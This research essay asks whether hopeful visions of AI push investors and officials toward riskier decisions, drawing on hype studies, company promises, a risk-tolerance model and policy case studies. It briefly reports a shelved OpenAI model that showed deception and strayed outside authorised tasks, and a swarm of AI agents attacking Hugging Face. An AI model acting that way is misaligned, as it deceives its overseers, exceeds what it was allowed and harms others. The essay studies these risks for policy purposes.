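Investors can act on a hopeful vision without waiting for voters or legislators. If AI will cure cancer and make the world several times richer, whoever builds it first will probably make a fortune, so investors fund the companies that promise to build it soon. Those companies then have to deliver, and anyone who asks them to slow down seems to be keeping patients from a cure. This is the strongest argument that positive visions lead to worse safety decisions, because it could hold even if the vision were entirely true.

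### From a promise to an obligation

In *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) argue that expectations about a new technology help to shape it, partly by attracting interest and money. For example, a carmaker's prediction of hydrogen cars can raise the money to build them.

Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, claimed that promises turn into requirements. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe this as a cycle:

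1. Someone makes a vague promise, such as clean cars that run on hydrogen.
2. Engineers and funders turn it into specific requirements, such as a tank that holds enough fuel for a long drive.
3. Funders pay for a project to meet those requirements and protect it from competition for a while.
4. The results lead to new promises, and the cycle repeats. The gap between promise and performance may shrink, but it doesn't always.

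Expectations can also collapse suddenly, then grow again a few years later. Joly and Le Renard (2021) add that promises can make a new technology look like a necessity. Once people see it that way, they are likely to argue about how fast to build it and forget to ask whether to build it at all.

Hydrogen cars in the United States went through all of this. *Moving beyond alternative fuel hype to decarbonize transportation* (Melton, Axsen and Sperling, 2016) traces their history through newspaper articles, prototypes and government funding. In 1999 DaimlerChrysler, Ford and General Motors each announced that they would sell hydrogen cars by 2004. In 2003 President George W. Bush proposed $1.3 billion for research and said that the first car driven by a child born that day might run on hydrogen. Federal funding rose from $65 million in 2000 to $330 million in 2007. The promise also shaped California's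 rules. Carmakers had struggled to meet the state's quota for zero-emission cars using battery models, and from 2003 they could comply with fuel-cell cars instead.

In 2009 the energy secretary told Congress that hydrogen cars were unlikely to reach the mass market within 20 years. By 2013 funding had fallen to less than a third of its peak, and almost no hydrogen cars had gone on sale. That year seven carmakers promised hydrogen cars again. *Toyota Mirai нового модельного года* (Сечнев, 2026) reports that Toyota sold 212 of its hydrogen saloons in America in the first nine months of 2026, and that the US mainland has 37 public hydrogen stations, all in California. Toyota now plans a hydrogen pickup for 2028. *Toyota's hydrogen pickup beats its electric one* (Popa, 2026) reports that the network it would use has added one station in three years.

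Melton and colleagues found no indication of whether the hype's net effect was good or bad. A promise that fails once can support work that succeeds decades later. Electric cars had a similar boom and bust in the 1990s, when General Motors built barely 1,000 of its first electric model and later scrapped most of them. Electric cars now make up more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide.

Hype can also end a stalemate. Carmakers don't want to build hydrogen cars until there are fuelling stations, and nobody wants to build the stations until there are cars. Bakker and Budde found in *Technological hype and disappointment* that excitement over hydrogen started a race to innovate, along with a race to make bigger claims. That was useful because hydrogen's main problem was that everyone was waiting. In AI, two laboratories that each wait for outside tests before releasing a model may be doing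 what a safety researcher wants. In that case, a promise large enough to end the waiting would make things worse.

### Cures that were always coming

Gene therapy is a closer comparison, because haste can kill patients. When scientists announced a draft of the human genome in 2000, President Clinton said it was conceivable that "our children's children" would know cancer only as a constellation. American regulators approved the first gene therapy in 2017. *Promises Past and Future* (Hilberg, Kleinhout-Vliek and colleagues, 2025) examined 176 newspaper articles from 2020 to 2023 and found that critical voices were rare, even though the treatments are extremely expensive and nobody knows how long the effects of some of them last. Expectations had persisted despite failed trials and the collapse of companies.

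In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a rare liver disorder, died four days after receiving the highest dose in an early gene therapy trial. *Regulatory and Scientific Advancements in Gene Therapy* reports that inspectors found the researchers had failed to report important safety information, enrolled ineligible patients and not obtained proper consent. Critics also pointed to the researchers' financial interest in good results. This is what we would expect if a promised cure had weakened caution, but it doesn't prove that it did. Researchers with modest hopes can also run careless trials, and money can motivate them whether or not anyone has promised a cure.

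A failed promise can still weaken rules. *Democracy versus innovation* (2019) observes that when a technology disappoints, its promoters blame too little money, too much legislation or an unready society, and few people question their credibility. Sometimes the excuse is true. Hydrogen cars, for example, did lack fueling stations. But a regulator who hears the excuse after every failure has no way to learn that the promise was wrong.

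But visions don't have to be grand to attract support. In *Sociology of low expectations*, Gardner, Samuel and Williams studied a team that offered deep brain stimulation to children with movement disorders. They argue that modest and uncertain hopes can also give a project momentum. So a foundation that wants to fund AI inspections could probably find partners without promising that inspections will lead to a golden age.

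### What the AI companies promised

The leading AI companies began with very large promises. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, said its aim was to "solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else". OpenAI announced itself in 2015 as a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its 2018 charter, it said its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. By 2023 it was writing of "turbocharging the global economy", and in 2025 Hassabis spoke of "curing terrible diseases", much longer lives and new sources of energy.

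Investors responded. Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, and in April 2025 a group led by the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in the company, then a record funding round for a private technology company.

The promise also became a requirement, much as Van Lente described. Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed to treat AGI as achieved when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. OpenAI had started as a nonprofit to avoid financial pressure, but within ten years it had accepted a deadline from its investors. SoftBank could cut the 2025 investment to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure as a for-profit company by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring that October and removed a cap on investors' profits.

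Other people use the promised benefits to argue against delay. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. By this reasoning, a regulator who delays a model for six months is responsible for any deaths the model might have prevented in that time.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that such promises form a "deep hype", which outlasts ordinary hype because the promised transformation lies in an undefined future where nobody can check it. Companies can call AGI imminent when they want money and distant when asked for results. In his view, this hype makes regulation look obsolete and private companies look like the natural stewards of humanity's future. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined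 Futures* (2024) blames researchers as well, for describing AI systems in ways the evidence didn't support.

Part of this criticism looks weaker now. Belsunces Gonçalves doubts that AGI is feasible, but AI has advanced very quickly since he wrote. Some of the promises were also easy to check. He cites a 2011 forecast by Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind, that gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, which no longer looks like an evasion. But the safety concern doesn't depend on the promises being false. Failed promises about hydrogen cars wasted money, whereas an AI company that keeps its promises will have built something powerful enough to do enormous harm.

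The companies can reply that they also call for safeguards in the same documents. OpenAI's charter warns of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It also says that if another safety-conscious project comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and help it. In 2023 OpenAI called for independent audits before releases and suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increase computing power. When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they asked Google for an ethics board.

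These safeguards were harder to enforce than the conditions on the money. SoftBank could withhold billions if OpenAI missed its deadline, but nobody outside OpenAI could make it honour the charter. The charter suggests that OpenAI might step aside when a rival has a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but doesn't specify who would judge the odds. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superintelligence, then disbanded the team within a year. Jan Leike, who had led it, said on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But in July 2025 OpenAI postponed a model with downloadable weights to run more safety tests, even though it was already under pressure from investors.

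The effects of hope and fear are also hard to separate. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if someone was going to develop AI anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". That email expressed worry about a rival, and it helped to start OpenAI. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, notes that pessimistic stories about AI have competed well for attention. Researchers who replaced every positive vision with a threat scenario might therefore raise just as much money for a race.

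### How much risk is worth taking

A simple model shows when a larger promised benefit should make people accept more danger. Suppose a government must decide whether to let a company build a much more powerful AI now or make it wait. Let p be the chance that building it now causes a disaster, B the benefit if all goes well, L the loss in a disaster and W the value of waiting. Building now is better on average when

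(1 − p)B − pL > W

and rearranging this gives the highest risk worth taking:

p = (B − W) / (B + L)

In this example, which uses invented units and numbers, L is 100 and W is 10. If the benefit is 50, the government should accept a risk of disaster of up to 40/150, or 27%. If a glowing vision raises its estimate of the benefit to 200, the limit becomes 190/300, or 63%, even though the evidence about the danger hasn't changed.

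But W would usually rise with B rather than stay at 10, because a larger benefit is also worth more when it comes late. A cure for cancer, for example, would still be valuable if it came five years later. If waiting removes the danger and keeps 90% of the benefit, W is 45 in the first case and 180 in the second, and the limits fall to 3% and 7%.

| Assumption about waiting | Highest tolerable risk, B = 50 | Highest tolerable risk, B = 200 |
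|---|---|---|
| Worth 10, however large the benefit | 27% | 63% |
| Keeps 90% of the benefit and removes the danger | 3% | 7% |
| Keeps 90% of the benefit but leaves a 5% risk | 8% | 11% |
| Keeps 90% and removes the danger, unless a reckless rival builds it first | 22% | 23% |

When waiting removes the danger, the tolerable risk of going ahead now cannot exceed the share of the benefit that waiting would lose. If waiting loses 10% of the benefit, a risk above 10% is not justified, however large the benefit. But if waiting is worth a fixed 10 units, the limit approaches 100% as the promised benefit grows.

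Visions encourage haste when they offer a large benefit that is available only now, such as "The first country to build superintelligence will control the century." The vision "AI will let our descendants live well for millions of years" promises far more but gives little reason to hurry. Nick Bostrom argued this in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), calculating that, if all future lives count equally, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

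Promised cures fall somewhere between these. A five-year delay would bring a cure too late for someone who will die of cancer in three years, while her grandchildren would lose very little. Nearly ten million people die of cancer every year, and Andreessen is right that delay has victims. A vision of cures could improve a decision if officials had been ignoring those people, but it makes the decision worse if they count the deaths that delay would cause and forget that a disaster would kill patients too.

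In the third row of the table, the AI still has a 5% chance of causing a disaster after the delay, so the government should tolerate slightly more risk today. If the government wasted the time and the risk stayed the same, waiting would have no advantage. A vision that includes specific work for researchers to finish during a pause therefore makes a stronger case for waiting than one that contains only praise for patience.

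The basic formula leaves out rivals. The last row adds a 50% chance that a rival builds the AI while the government waits, with a 40% risk of disaster. This raises the limit to about 22% or 23%, and the size of the benefit then makes almost no difference. An official who believes she faces such a rival will be in a hurry whether or not she has read a hopeful essay. The calculation also assumes that building first stops the rival. If it makes the rival hurry instead, the limit should be lower.

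The loss may also fall mostly on people other than the decision-maker. In the earlier example, the benefit was 50 and the value of waiting was 10. If a company would bear only 10 of the 100 units of harm, its tolerable risk would be 40/60, or 67%, compared with 27% for society. Making companies pay for the harm they cause might restrain them more than persuading their directors to lower their hopes for AI.

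In the model, estimates of risk and benefit are also separate, but people's view of one can affect their view of the other. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000), people who received favourable information about the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power tended to judge the risks lower as well. If officials react to AI in this way, a vision of cures could both raise B and lower p, even if it contained no information about danger. A government could guard against this by having one group estimate the risk before hearing about the benefits.

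Finally, governments rarely face an all-or-nothing choice about AI. If specialised medical AI could deliver most of the promised cures, a government could approve it and still delay more general systems. Officials would see this option more easily if a vision named the kind of AI each benefit requires, rather than saying only that "AI will cure disease".

### Blueprints and the people who impose them

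Karl Popper's objection to utopian planning doesn't depend on investment. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he argued that rebuilding a whole society to match an ideal requires concentrated power, because people with other ideals will resist. Rulers with that much power tend to silence complaints, so they don't find out when the plan is hurting people. The work also takes longer than a lifetime, and if the next generation wants a different society, the sacrifices were for nothing.

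China's Great Leap Forward, during which tens of millions of people starved, shows how suppressing criticism can lead to deaths. From 1958, local officials reported enormous harvests because the plan called for them, and the state took grain based on those reports. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959, Mao Zedong dismissed him.

Popper's argument still allows for some concrete visions. He approved of blueprints for single institutions, such as health insurance or courts of arbitration, because a mistake in one does limited damage and people can correct it. A detailed plan for inspecting AI developers is that kind of blueprint, while a plan for the values that all of humanity should hold after superintelligence is the kind he feared. Popper also thought that people agree more easily about evils than about ideals, which gives a coalition a reason to start with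 the inspections.

AI could make his fear about power more serious. A dictator with a blueprint has always needed soldiers, clerks and engineers, who could refuse or work badly. If AI can do their jobs, a company or government that controls the best systems might impose its vision on everyone else without their help. Even well-meaning leaders might try this if they were confident that their future was the best one, and a vivid description could make them more confident.

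A good vision can leave the final outcome open, as MacAskill's viatopia does. That helps, but a group could still seize power and say it is only keeping humanity's options open until everyone has had time to think. People would need to know who could remove the group and when.

Keeping quiet about good futures wouldn't stop promises from attracting money and weakening caution, because the most powerful companies and governments already have visions of their own. Outsiders can object to those visions more effectively if the companies and governments say who would control the AI, who could overrule those in control, and which steps would be irreversible. OpenAI's promise to benefit all of humanity specifies none of this, so almost anyone can agree with it, including people who would be horrified by the details.

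## Whether AI scenarios have changed decisions so far

People have been publishing detailed scenarios about advanced AI for several years, so we can look for signs that anyone in power has acted on them. A decision about money, staff or rules is better evidence if the person responsible cites a scenario as a reason for it. Prizes, podcasts and famous readers show only that a scenario got attention.

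### What followed the hopeful exercises

Russell and Bouée wrote in *The secret to designing a positive future with AI?* that participants in the World Economic Forum's project on economic futures would identify what a long-term vision implies for "present-day policy decisions". But when the Forum published the project's report in November 2021, the stated aim was to start a discussion. No government seems to have adopted a policy and credited the report's six futures. The Forum's *Annual Report 2024-2025* describes a newer series of economic scenarios and a group of ministers and chief executives who meet regularly to turn the Forum's work on growth into action. Those meetings bring the Forum's ideas to people with budgets, but they aren't evidence that anyone spent the money differently.

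The Future of Life Institute's 2022 *Worldbuilding competition* required more detail than most visions contain. Entrants had to describe a hopeful 2045 in which AGI had existed for at least five years, and supply two events and one statistic for each year from 2022, so every full entry included some account of the transition. The contest attracted 352 people in 144 teams and offered up to $100,000 in prizes. The institute hoped the entries would "inspire real-world initiatives", but the follow-up it lists is a podcast and other media work. In its description of the podcast, *Imagine A World*, the institute endorses none of the eight winning worlds and says it hopes to "grow the conversation".

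The institute's later grants are closer to a changed decision. In *Realising Aspirational Futures*, Jones (2024) invited researchers to design institutions that could govern AGI, because people assume this is impossible when they have no clear account of how it could work. He also asked for studies of AI's effect on poverty, health, energy and climate, since vague promises of cures were helping to drive a race between companies. The Future of Life Institute (2024) gave $15,000 each to 16 of the 130 entrants. Six of the 16 worked on institutions, including a treaty against misaligned AGI and a "CERN for AI", a shared international laboratory modelled on the one for particle physics.

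The Future of Life Institute made these grants because it thought concrete positive proposals were missing. But it already believed this when it ran the contest, so the grants don't show that any of the 144 worlds changed its mind. Its next large grant in this area paid for more visions. It gave $485,000 to the Foresight Institute's Existential Hope programme (Future of Life Institute, *Foresight Institute*, 2026), about twice the total of the 16 earlier grants.

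That programme produced *AI Pathways*, the two futures built around tool AI and defensive technology. The Foresight Institute consulted 26 people for it, including some from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also turned milestones from each future into questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, offering $5,000 for the best comments, and launched a free course in worldbuilding. elteerkers, posting for the team, described the course as a way to bring these issues to a wider audience. These activities may eventually influence someone, such as a student who later joins a ministry, but nobody has published a follow-up on what the readers and students did afterwards.

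The Foresight Institute was already making its much larger grants for AI research before it published *AI Pathways*, so those grants are weak evidence that the visions changed its decisions. A Foresight Institute newsletter put the grants at about $5 million a year, and fundsforNGOs lists about $3 million a year for 2026. The institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* includes, among its criteria for proposals, how far they would reduce existential risk from AI. Reviewers who apply this criterion are judging whether a proposal would help prevent a harm, even though the institute also promotes hopeful futures.

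Organisers continue to spend money on attracting attention. XPRIZE's *Lights, Camera, Moonshot* announces a $3.5 million competition for science-fiction films, 35 times the prize money in the 2022 contest. The organisers cite *Star Trek*, which showed handheld communicators long before anyone could buy one. Good governance is harder to copy from a film than a gadget is, because it requires the agreement of legislators, companies and other countries.

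### Money for defensive technology

The clearest case of follow-up began with *My techno-optimism*, a late 2023 essay by Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain. The essay argues for speeding up technologies that protect people. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained its central image, in which a person with a bear behind him stands at a fork between a road to a bright castle and a road to a dark one. It is dangerous for him either to stand still or to run without looking.

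Six months later, *Introducing def/acc at EF* (Clifford, 2024) announced a programme for companies building such technologies, and recommended and quoted Buterin's essay. The interviewer at 80,000 Hours said the essay had inspired the programme. Matt Clifford co-founded Entrepreneurs First (EF), which pays people a living allowance for 12 weeks while they look for partners and ideas, then offers to invest $250,000 in the companies it likes. Microsoft added up to $350,000 in cloud computing credits for participating start-ups.

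This meets the standard for follow-up, because an investor with money to commit gave the idea as a reason. How much difference the essay made is less clear. In 2023 Clifford advised the British government on its AI Safety Institute and helped lead negotiations for an international summit, and he came back asking what he could do in the private sector. So he would probably have backed something similar anyway. He also notes that the terms are the same on all of Entrepreneurs First's programmes, so some of the money might otherwise have gone to other start-ups.

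The essay also fits poorly with the view that detail makes visions useful. In 2023, Buterin put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI at around 10%, and he combined that warning with a direction to move in, without describing a finished society. The Foresight Institute wrote its own version partly because defensive acceleration had "often remained abstract". Perhaps the idea spread because people with different plans could all adopt it. According to 80,000 Hours, both Marc Andreessen and a well-known account that warns AI will kill everyone praised it.

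The d/acc movement has attracted praise more easily than funding. More than two years after the essay, Owocki (2026) wrote in *The d/acc Ecosystem* that the movement "has a funding problem" and still needed somebody to map and vet its projects. Owocki runs a platform that funds such projects, so he has an interest in reporting a lack of funding, but also in making the movement look successful.

### Who read *AI 2027*

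No hopeful exercise is known to have reached as high in government as *AI 2027*. In it, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say their goal is accuracy, though they also hoped to start a conversation about how to steer towards good futures. In a comment on strategy, the AI Futures Project ranked reaching powerful groups third at most, after being right and explaining the ideas clearly to a wide audience.

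Vice President JD Vance is the best-documented reader of the scenario among government officials. In a May 2025 conversation in Rome, which the columnist Ross Douthat published as *JD Vance on his faith and Trump's most controversial policies*, Vance told Douthat that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

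His record looks much the same before and after that interview. In February 2025 he had told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. In July 2025 he appeared at "Winning the AI Race", an event where officials and technology investors presented the administration's AI Action Plan (Fortune, 2025). The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* quotes three priorities that a White House official later drew from the plan: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology.

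The plan did call for research on how to understand and control AI systems. That fits *AI 2027*, but many researchers had been asking for such research for years. The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) describes the views on AI and work that Vance held by June 2026, but says it is unclear how they would become policy. Platformer's article describes the administration taking fears about AI more seriously in 2026. By then AI systems had become much better at hacking, which is a simpler explanation for the change than the influence of a scenario officials could have read a year earlier.

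Vance read the scenario, and there is perhaps a hint that it changed his judgement, but there is no evidence that it changed a decision. He admitted that he didn't know whether a pause was possible, which is milder than his speech in Paris. But he was answering a question about an emergency, and nobody had asked him the same question before he read the scenario.

His answer also suggests that a threat scenario can have an effect its writers didn't want. In *AI 2027*, fear of China pushes American leaders to carry on with a model they have reason to distrust. An official might read this as a warning against racing, or might mainly notice how close behind China is.

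A second White House official, the adviser Sriram Krishnan, was angry when Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their forecasts later, according to Marcus in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. They then added a note that when they published the scenario, they had considered 2027 the single most likely year, and that their median dates were later. In September 2026 Kokotajlo gave about a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028, and two months later he thought this was slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. Krishnan's complaint looks weaker now, but putting a date in a title is still risky, because an official who felt misled in 2025 may not check in 2026 whether the forecasts have moved earlier again.

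The decision most directly traceable to *AI 2027* is a small grant for more scenarios. Scott Alexander, through his blog Astral Codex Ten, awarded $30,000 towards the work of Bengüsu Özcan's team, which writes AI scenarios for European officials, citing the encouraging American reception of *AI 2027*. Alexander is one of that scenario's five named writers, so his judgment of it is not independent. Özcan's team works at the Centre for Future Generations, which lists an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo among the models for its own.

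Manifund's fundraising page *AI Futures Project* makes a more testable claim, that people trying to make AI go well make foreseeable mistakes because they haven't thought through the future in detail. Its example is that they underestimate what can go wrong when a company uses a powerful model internally before selling it. A researcher could check this by asking people who draft AI laws when they first thought of covering internal use and what prompted them.

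### Government scenarios and crisis games

In autumn 2023, shortly before the international summit at Bletchley Park, Britain's Government Office for Science prepared five AI scenarios for 2030. They range from a world where AI disappoints to one where developers openly release highly capable but unpredictable models. The prime minister announced the AI Safety Institute around the same time. The institute grew out of a taskforce that the government had set up months earlier, so the scenarios could at most have affected how ministers explained the institute or what it studied first.

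The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, took a more balanced approach in *Assessing Potential Future Artificial Intelligence Risks, Benefits and Policy Imperatives* (2024). Its expert group picked ten benefits to pursue, ten risks to avoid and ten policy priorities, including clearer rules on who is liable when AI causes harm. Legislators were already debating liability, so a later liability law wouldn't show that the report had influenced it. Neither the British office nor the OECD appears to have published an evaluation of how governments used its work.

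Crisis games ask people to make decisions within a scenario. The AI Futures Project runs them with participants from universities, technology companies and public policy, according to a copy of its Wikipedia entry, and is developing more for decision-makers, according to its fundraising page. In a longer-running game called Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies over several simulated years. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 of these games in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. They reported that races were destabilising and that players often reached international agreements that proved fragile. They believe the game taught players how complicated AI governance is, but they ran the game themselves and didn't study what players did in their jobs afterwards.

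Two exercises run by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency probably shaped the contents of an official playbook but didn't cause the decision to write it, since the agency had planned it before the first exercise. In June 2024 the agency brought together more than 50 experts from government and industry to act out an attack involving AI, and it held a second exercise that September. The playbook, published in January 2025, explains how companies and agencies should share information about such attacks. As with Yahaba's planners, the people who organised the exercise would also write the document.

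### Starting from the decisions

Another way to look for influence is to start with important decisions and look at what the people responsible said they wanted. The table covers five recent decisions.

| Decision | Harm to prevent | State to reach |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | An incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion in damage | Advances in medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science; a public computing cluster |
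| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Similar catastrophes | None in any detail |
| Illinois audit law (2026) | Similar catastrophes | Independent audits of every large developer each year from 2028 |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | Deception, and straying outside authorised tasks | A model that meets the company's alignment standards |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Serious AI incidents | None with a deadline or a common limit on risk |

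Only SB 53 clearly names both benefits and harms. Its findings do little more than list the benefits that AI could bring Californians, then warn of hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The law is more concrete about a computing cluster, which it asks a group of experts to plan so that researchers could use it in the public interest. Nearly all the duties on developers concern the harms. Developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and may not punish employees who warn of dangers.

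The main ideas in SB 53 predate *AI 2027*, though the scenario may have helped the bill's supporters win votes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. The group's draft report of March 2025 drew lessons from the history of tobacco, energy and the internet, and it already favoured transparency, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. *AI 2027* came out two weeks later. SB 53's computing cluster is older than the report, because the vetoed bill also included one.

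The RAISE Act's sponsors also introduced their bill in March 2025. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version closer to California's, she said it would create a common standard among leading technology states while the federal government lagged behind. Policies often spread this way, with one state citing another's law, which suggests that a vision might have more effect by influencing the first state to act than by persuading fifty legislatures.

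Illinois added the annual audits, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes them as the first such requirement in a state law. A world in which outsiders examine every large developer each year is close to the desired future in the earlier inspection example. Even if someone had published that example as a vision in 2025, the match alone would not prove that it influenced the law, because auditors already check banks and a legislator could easily have borrowed the idea from there.

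OpenAI cited internal test results to explain why it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards for alignment (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). A positive vision or a threat scenario might have influenced those standards when they were set. To find out, a researcher would have to study how OpenAI wrote them, because there was much less left to decide once the results arrived.

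The Paris Call, signed by six countries and ten companies, shows how little a shared aim can commit its signatories to. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the call promises shared alerts about serious incidents, but outside testing only "where appropriate". A signatory could therefore skip testing by saying it wasn't appropriate. A more concrete text, such as one naming the models to test and the date, would have been easier to enforce but might have had fewer signatures.

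Events in Congress in autumn 2026 suggest that warnings of danger move legislators fastest. On 11 September, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that warnings from people inside Anthropic had alarmed members. Senator Bernie Sanders had already arranged a private briefing for both parties. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists an investigator of an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, among the speakers. A week after the briefing date, lawmakers presented a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

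One scenario writer, Kokotajlo, did testify to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, and he published his speech as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026). His scenarios had made him well known, which may help explain the invitation. But in the speech he introduced himself as a former OpenAI forecaster and warned that companies could soon run swarms hundreds of times larger than the thousand or so AI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Scenarios may matter mostly by making their writers people legislators call when something goes wrong, an influence that would be hard to find in the text of any bill.

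### Why these cases can't settle the question

Which kind of future appears to matter in the table depends largely on which decisions it includes. All five are safety measures, and people who write safety measures naturally describe dangers. The AI Action Plan, which seeks American leadership in AI, would have added a decision aimed at reaching a desired future. The table therefore doesn't establish that fear of harm drives AI decisions and positive visions don't.

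Laws also have to define harms because a court can decide whether an incident injured more than 50 people, but not whether a company has brought a flourishing society closer. A legislator inspired by a positive vision of AI might therefore write a bill that mentions only catastrophes.

If a text doesn't cite a vision, that is only weak evidence that no vision influenced it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there was a 20% chance beforehand that a vision influenced a bill, and that 5% of bills with such an influence would mention it. If the bill doesn't mention a vision, the chance falls only to about 19%. Interviewing the drafters would be more informative. If 60% of the drafters who had been influenced would say so when asked, and none of the others would, a "no" would lower the chance from 20% to about 9%.

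Counting the decisions each kind of scenario has influenced can also make positive visions look less persuasive than they are when they are rarer than threat scenarios. If officials see nine threat scenarios for every positive vision, and both kinds are equally persuasive, threat scenarios will account for nine-tenths of the decisions that any scenario influences.

Five cases are very few. Even if they were a random sample, and interviews proved that visions had influenced none of them, visions could still influence as many as 45% of such decisions, because at that rate about 5% of random samples of five would include no influenced decisions (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). More case studies would help, but they couldn't show what the same officials would have done without the scenario.

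### A trial with real proposals

An experiment could show that, at least for an early step in the chain. Suppose a foundation has a shortlist of 12 proposals on AI safety and governance. It recruits legislative aides, civil servants and laboratory staff, gives everyone the same short summary of each proposal, and asks them to rank all 12. It then assigns each person at random to one of four groups:

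| | No threat scenario | Threat scenario |
|---|---|---|
| **No vision** | Reads an unrelated history of equal length | Reads how a lack of inspections leads to a disaster |
| **Vision** | Reads how inspections came to work, and what life is like afterwards | Reads shorter versions of both, in random order |

Everyone reads for the same 40 minutes and then ranks the proposals again. Several writers should each write a version of each text, because otherwise the trial might only measure one writer's talent.

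The organisers also need a way to judge which rankings are better. Before the trial, a panel that hasn't seen the texts could score the proposals on cost, feasibility and how many known dangers they address. But the panel may overlook some problems, so the organisers should add a few invented proposals with serious flaws and tell participants that some aren't real. One could fund inspectors who have no legal right to enter a laboratory, and another could protect model weights from outside hackers while leaving every employee with full access. If people who read the vision rank the inspection proposal near the top more often than other participants do, the vision has made their judgement worse.

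The trial would need about 350 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between those who read a vision and those who didn't. Adjusting for each participant's initial views, as measured by the first ranking, would lower this number. If first and second scores correlate at 0.7, about 180 participants would be enough, or 45 per group. Testing whether the vision works differently alongside a threat scenario would take about four times as many for an effect of the same size.

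The foundation should also attach money to the rankings. It could announce that it will draw four participants at random and give $15,000 to the real proposal each ranked highest. That would cost $60,000, less than the prize money in the worldbuilding contest, and would turn some of the judgements into funding decisions.

Unlike the hosts of the freight studies, the foundation could get everyone's advice and still have a comparison group. After the second ranking, it could give all participants the texts they hadn't read and ask them to rank the proposals a third time. Six months later, someone who doesn't know which group each person was in could check what the aides had drafted and what the civil servants had funded. Because everyone would have read all the texts by then, any difference between the groups would reflect only which text they read first. An organiser who cares more about lasting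 effects would have to leave out the third ranking and tell the host why.

Laboratories could run their own version with old release decisions. Staff who weren't involved in a decision would see the model's test results, with its name removed, and choose whether to release it, delay it or restrict who could use it. The laboratory knows which models later caused trouble, so it could check whether staff who had read a vision beforehand noticed the warning signs more or less often than the rest.

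## Whether AI safety neglects good medium-term outcomes

People who call for more positive visions often claim that AI safety does little work on good medium-term outcomes and that its priorities are therefore wrong. The first claim could be true without the second. Few people, for example, would say a fire brigade has the wrong priorities because it does not work on making houses pleasant to live in.

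### Where the money and the people go

The estimates for 13 funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals include some double counting because a few of the funders give money through others on the list.

More than half of the 2026 total should come from one foundation, Coefficient Giving. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the foundation's largest AI safety grant ever was $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that does alignment research. Its grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be deceptive, and $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The foundation is also looking for people to start new organisations, and every idea in its *Build something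 important* aims to reduce catastrophic risk.

The Future of Life Institute's $485,000 grant for the Existential Hope programme was about 0.3% of the grant to Resolution. The gap in funding exaggerates the difference in effort, because describing a future costs much less than running experiments on large models.

Staff numbers may be a fairer measure. By a rough count, 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organisations in 2025. Forethought employed about eight of them, and three other groups that work on human values or collective deliberation employed about 24 in total, which together makes about 3%. Someone else might count different groups, and the count leaves out most academics, including political scientists who have studied dictatorship for decades.

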